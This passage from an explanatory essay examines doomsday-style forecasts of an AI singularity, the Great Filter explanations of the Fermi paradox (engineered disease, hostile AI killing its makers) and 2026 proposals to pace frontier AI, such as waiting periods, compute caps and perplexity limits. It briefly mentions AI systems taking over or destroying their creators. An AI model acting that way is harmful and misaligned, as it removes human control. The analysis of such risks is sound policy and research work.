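The body of the paper shows how much depends on who counts as an observer. There, the doubling time of 5 to 10 years describes interest in anthropic reasoning, the study of what follows from one's own position as an observer. For AI researchers, Turchin gives a doubling time of 2.2 years. These are the results for somebody who asked in 2021:

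| Random member of | Doubling time | Even chance of the end by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The years since 1951 | – | 2091 | 2651 |
| People interested in anthropic reasoning, slow estimate | 10 years | 2031 | 2054 |
| People interested in anthropic reasoning, fast estimate | 5 years | 2026 | 2038 |
| AI researchers | 2.2 years | 2023 | 2028 |

The table includes very different groups, and the argument gives no basis for choosing the right one. Even the last row is uncertain, because Turchin also says that the number of AI researchers grows tenfold per decade, which means it doubles every three years.

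The forecast also depends on when it is made. With a ten-year doubling time, someone who asked in 2011 would have got an even chance of the end coming by 2021, and someone who asks in 2026 gets an even chance by 2036. If the growth continued until the end, about half of everyone who ever asked would be right to expect it within ten years, but none of them could tell whether they were in that half.

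The number of AI researchers could also stop growing before the end. Turchin cites an estimate of a million researchers working on neural networks, and about 25 million programmers in the world. If the number of researchers doubled every 2.2 years, it would reach the number of programmers in fewer than five doublings, or about ten years. If it then stayed level for a century, most researchers would live during the plateau, and a random one would probably be decades from the end. The "end" could also be a safe success, a catastrophe from some other cause, or a loss of interest in the subject. Turchin calls the calculation "just a speculation", and it adds nothing to the case for a date around 2030.

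### The silence of the galaxy

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many planets. One response is that some barrier, which Hanson calls the "Great Filter", stops almost everything on the way from lifeless matter to a civilisation visible from other stars. We are already past the barrier if it is the origin of life, but it is just ahead of us if civilisations usually destroy themselves soon after inventing powerful technology.

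We can't tell from the silence of the sky whether the filter is early or late. Suppose we start with equal chances of an early filter, a late filter and no filter. Silence rules out the no-filter case, which raises the chance of a late filter from a third to a half. That is a real reason for worry, but the increase comes entirely from ruling out that case. We would need evidence from biology or technology to choose between an early filter and a late one.

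The physician John Sotos proposed engineered disease as the late filter. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the survival formula that Shovelain and Turchin later built on, with E for the number of agents and P for each one's yearly chance of ending civilisation. Half of all civilisations facing these odds are gone after about

0.7 / (E × P) years

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time would be 39 years. At one in a hundred million, it would be about 390 years. Sotos concludes that our civilisation's median survival time is decades to centuries.

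After 80 median lifetimes, only one civilisation in 10^24 is left. Even if the median lifetime were a century, 8,000 years would be enough to empty the galaxy.

This result depends on E and P staying constant everywhere. If one civilisation in a million found a lasting defence, one in a million would survive, which is a much weaker filter than one in 10^24. Sotos also assumes that the first attack always ends the civilisation. He generalised an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. Cooper's civilisation lasts 8,000 years on average, because each attack removes about half the potential attackers. With the same numbers, Sotos's formula gives a median lifespan of six hours.

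The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed AI as the filter. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so civilisations meet superintelligence while they still live on one planet. He thinks this limits them to 100 to 200 years of radio communication. On optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, the galaxy produces one communicating civilisation per century, and the number present at any time is

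N = 0.01 × L

where L is the lifetime in years. This gives one or two, which fits the silence.

But Garrett notes that biologists often think life and intelligence are many orders of magnitude rarer than he assumes. If they are 100,000 times rarer, civilisations could last ten million years and still only about one would exist at a time. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that even optimistic assumptions allow typical lifetimes of up to about 5,000 years.

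Garrett has since offered a rival to his own earlier explanation. In *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025), civilisations survive but move on to technologies we can't detect. A technology that improves about a millionfold between becoming visible and becoming obsolete goes through 20 doublings. We have a century to notice it if each doubling takes five years, but only 20 years if each takes one. The equation is the same as before, with the period of visibility in place of the lifetime, so a galaxy full of thriving civilisations could be as silent as one whose civilisations had died out.

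Another problem with AI as a filter is that a hostile AI is itself a technological civilisation that could expand, as *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, an online post from 2023, notes. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* adds that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably have some interest in spreading. Even an AI that isn't aggressive might spread. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that once a civilisation has AI and self-running industry, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least a few quiet probes.

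Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to space, so his filter has to destroy the AI along with its makers, for instance in a nuclear war fought by automated weapons. It would also have to do this almost every time, because by his own figures the galaxy has produced about ten million civilisations in the past billion years, and a single expanding AI could have filled it. This is less of a problem for Sotos's diseases, because a civilisation that dies of one need not leave a successor.

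A reply to an older post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, suggests that we would see nothing if such AIs spread at close to the speed of light. An AI that set out from 50,000 light years away at 99% of that speed would arrive only about 500 years after the first light from its departure, so we might get little warning of one already on its way. But at that speed an AI could cross the whole galaxy in about 100,000 years, so the suggestion doesn't explain how Earth has remained undisturbed for billions of years if nearly every civilisation creates one.

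## How has the argument been used in decisions about AI?

When AI companies acted on the danger argument in 2026, they cited the pace of AI development rather than humanity's place in history. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up.

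Pacing means choosing the speed of AI progress rather than halting it, as a pause would. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes going faster while security is good and slower when more acceleration would overwhelm institutions, but adds that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. Several competing versions of pacing appeared within the next two weeks.

### Speed limits and waiting periods

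Ord lists restrictions that governments or companies could place on self-improvement, including limits on how much ability may rise per month, enforced pauses at set levels of ability, and bans on some methods. To enforce a monthly limit, a regulator would need to know how capable a company's unreleased models were. It would also help to know the company's generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes.

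On 30 November Amodei announced two voluntary steps at Anthropic. First, the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Second, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

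In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. He also wants governments to be able to block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. But he calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are large, and he thinks people can build it safely.

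A waiting period sets a minimum generation time. By Ord's theorem, a minimum that applied to every round of improvement would rule out a finite-time singularity, though most of the acceleration leading up to it could remain. Anthropic's promise is narrower because it covers only models that advance the frontier. During the two-week wait, staff can keep using the previous model and improve the software around it.

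### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate the effect of Anthropic starting a training run six weeks late. The median estimate was that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can put six more weeks of improvements into the run.

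If the postponed model would have made research 6% faster, for example, working without it for 42 days would lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. A long delay to one training run can therefore cause a short delay overall. These figures are illustrative and are not Lifland's inputs.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again and again. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model to see how much later superintelligence would arrive. The table combines their results with Lifland's estimates for two earlier milestones:

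| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

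Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these waits would gain that much time. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting gains 2.6 days at the shorter setting and 2.1 at the longer one, so gaining a year would probably require waiting about six months or more.

Limiting computing power might work better. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because a cap acts at once but a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

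### What can one company do alone?

A company that slows down alone can delay the first dangerous system only until a rival builds one. Suppose Anthropic stopped all its work for six weeks while a competitor two weeks behind carried on. The first dangerous system would arrive two weeks later, not six, and the competitor would have built it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The phrase describes what Anthropic gives up by pausing better than it describes the benefit to anyone else.

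Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such steps. He writes that recruits who choose Anthropic for its safety practices tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take more interest in the same practices. Anthropic also committed on its own to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the industry. But giving evaluators this access does little to reduce a company's lead, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay.

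The estimate of two to three days also measures only when capabilities arrive, and Amodei's stated aim was a safer model. Six weeks of extra security work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived just as soon. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an extreme version, in which a company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. This delays no capabilities, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. However, the model assumes that safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured by how much.

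Critics who expect safety research to take longer find Anthropic's steps far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judges that the new promise amounts to slowing to 85 km/h. If self-improvement needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, as he supposes, fourteen days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

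Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

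Amodei and these critics agree that the danger is close and that more time would help, but they disagree about whether making AI safe will take one or two extra years of work or many.

### Limits on how far AI may surpass people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. It proposes that AI companies agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and raise that limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They argue that a system vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

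If this is right, slowing down isn't enough, because slow progress toward an uncontrollable system still produces one. But a ceiling works only if people can measure how close a system is to it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure a week earlier.

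Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity that no company's model may go below until people can understand and monitor AI well enough.

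Pachocki acknowledged that companies' scores are hard to compare, that they don't correspond to particular dangerous abilities, that they miss improvements made after the main training, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a company might already be able to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. A limit might therefore push companies towards more of that training without slowing their progress much.

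Larsen and colleagues also point out that companies could cheat. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct words a probability of zero. More subtly, a company could make the model with a perplexity of 8 give one correct word in a hundred a probability of 1 in 10^20. Its perplexity would rise to about 12, but it would be nearly as useful as before.

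Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a flawed standard can slow some progress now and auditors can improve it later. The commentator Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's two principles a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He is right about the proposal's practical effect as long as it includes no number and no one to judge compliance.

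### The cost of waiting

If superintelligence would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. On that basis, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 of a percentage point. Gould and Bostock expect a 14-day wait to cause a 37-day delay, for which the threshold is less than 0.1 of a percentage point. The death toll is therefore a strong reason to avoid a long delay that achieves nothing, but only a weak reason to avoid a short one that makes AI even slightly safer.

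The calculation changes if a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, that investors are easily scared off, and that a pause would probably end the surge. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Under Bostrom's assumptions, if the risk starts at 20%, a pause with a 10% chance of becoming permanent would have to cut it to about 11% to be worthwhile.

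Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though a general pause would be a much bigger shock. The fear of a permanent pause also conflicts with another common argument for continuing development, that rivals would never stop, because the more determined the rivals are, the less likely a pause is to be permanent.

A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older essay, argues that sudden jumps in ability cause almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment, and that a pause makes such jumps more likely. Researchers might keep finding better methods while a rule stopped companies from using them, then apply them all at once when the rule ended. Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every way of slowing AI builds up unused progress. They answer that a delay does harm on balance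 only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that governments could lift the limits gradually. They would also limit the search for better training methods.

### Competition with China

Amodei's main reason for not stopping is that an authoritarian state might get ahead. He says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that this lead matters less than computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over research, computing power increasingly replaces researchers.

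If American and Chinese companies now spend 64% of their computing power on capabilities research, and only the American companies cut that share to 15%, the United States would still have about twice as much computing power for this research as China. But Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies couldn't. If four equal American companies each faced a united China, the cap would leave each with about half as much as China. Chip smuggling would also reduce the American lead.

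Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing down AI development in America would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. Competition therefore limits how long the United States can slow down alone, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown of some months. A slowdown of several years would probably require China's agreement.

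### Does protection need superintelligence?

Another argument for continuing to develop AI is that people may need advanced AI to escape the danger. In their 2018 draft, Shovelain and Turchin conclude that only a global control system could prevent a catastrophe once many people have dangerous technologies. It would have to cover the whole Earth and any space colonies, recognise dangerous work early, and be able to enforce its rules. They call a superintelligent AI in charge of the world the "best candidate" for such a system, but warn that creating one carries significant risks.

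The draft also describes two alternatives. Countries might hand power to a stronger United Nations after smaller disasters showed them the danger, or one country might impose its rule on the rest, perhaps through something like a world war. The draft also mentions monitoring by AI with narrow abilities. If such monitoring were enough, people could get the protection without the superintelligence, and the argument for hurrying would fail. It may well be enough to guard against dangerous AI, since training the most advanced models takes huge data centres, which are easier to find than a small biology laboratory.

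### Critics of the singularity frame

Some critics think talk of a coming singularity mainly serves the companies that build AI. Amodei writes that Anthropic has been accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit oneself) because of its warnings and its support for regulation. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a commentary on his January essay, rejects the charge that he stokes fear to protect his market position and credits him with a genuine sense of duty.

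Outsiders can't determine Amodei's motives, but they can ask who gains from each proposal. In Larsen and Dean's example, shifting computing power away from capabilities research raises the share left for customers from 19% to 51%, so a company under such a cap would have far more to sell. A limit on everyone's AI capabilities would also protect today's leading companies from being overtaken. These gains are good reasons not to let companies write the rules, but they aren't evidence that the danger is invented, because a company can also profit from a true warning.

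Other critics object to the attention given to future risks. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that such letters focus on hypothetical risks and ignore harm that AI companies already do. Their examples included exploiting workers, taking people's data, producing large amounts of synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They asked for rules that enforce transparency.

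The objection has some force because attention is limited, but efforts to address present and future harms overlap more than it implies. Amodei wants the law to require independent testing, public reports of serious incidents and outside evaluators inside the companies. These measures would help expose present harms as well as future ones, and would be useful even if AI never sped up its own development again. Most of the benefit of a waiting period or a cap on research computing, however, depends on the acceleration being real and dangerous.
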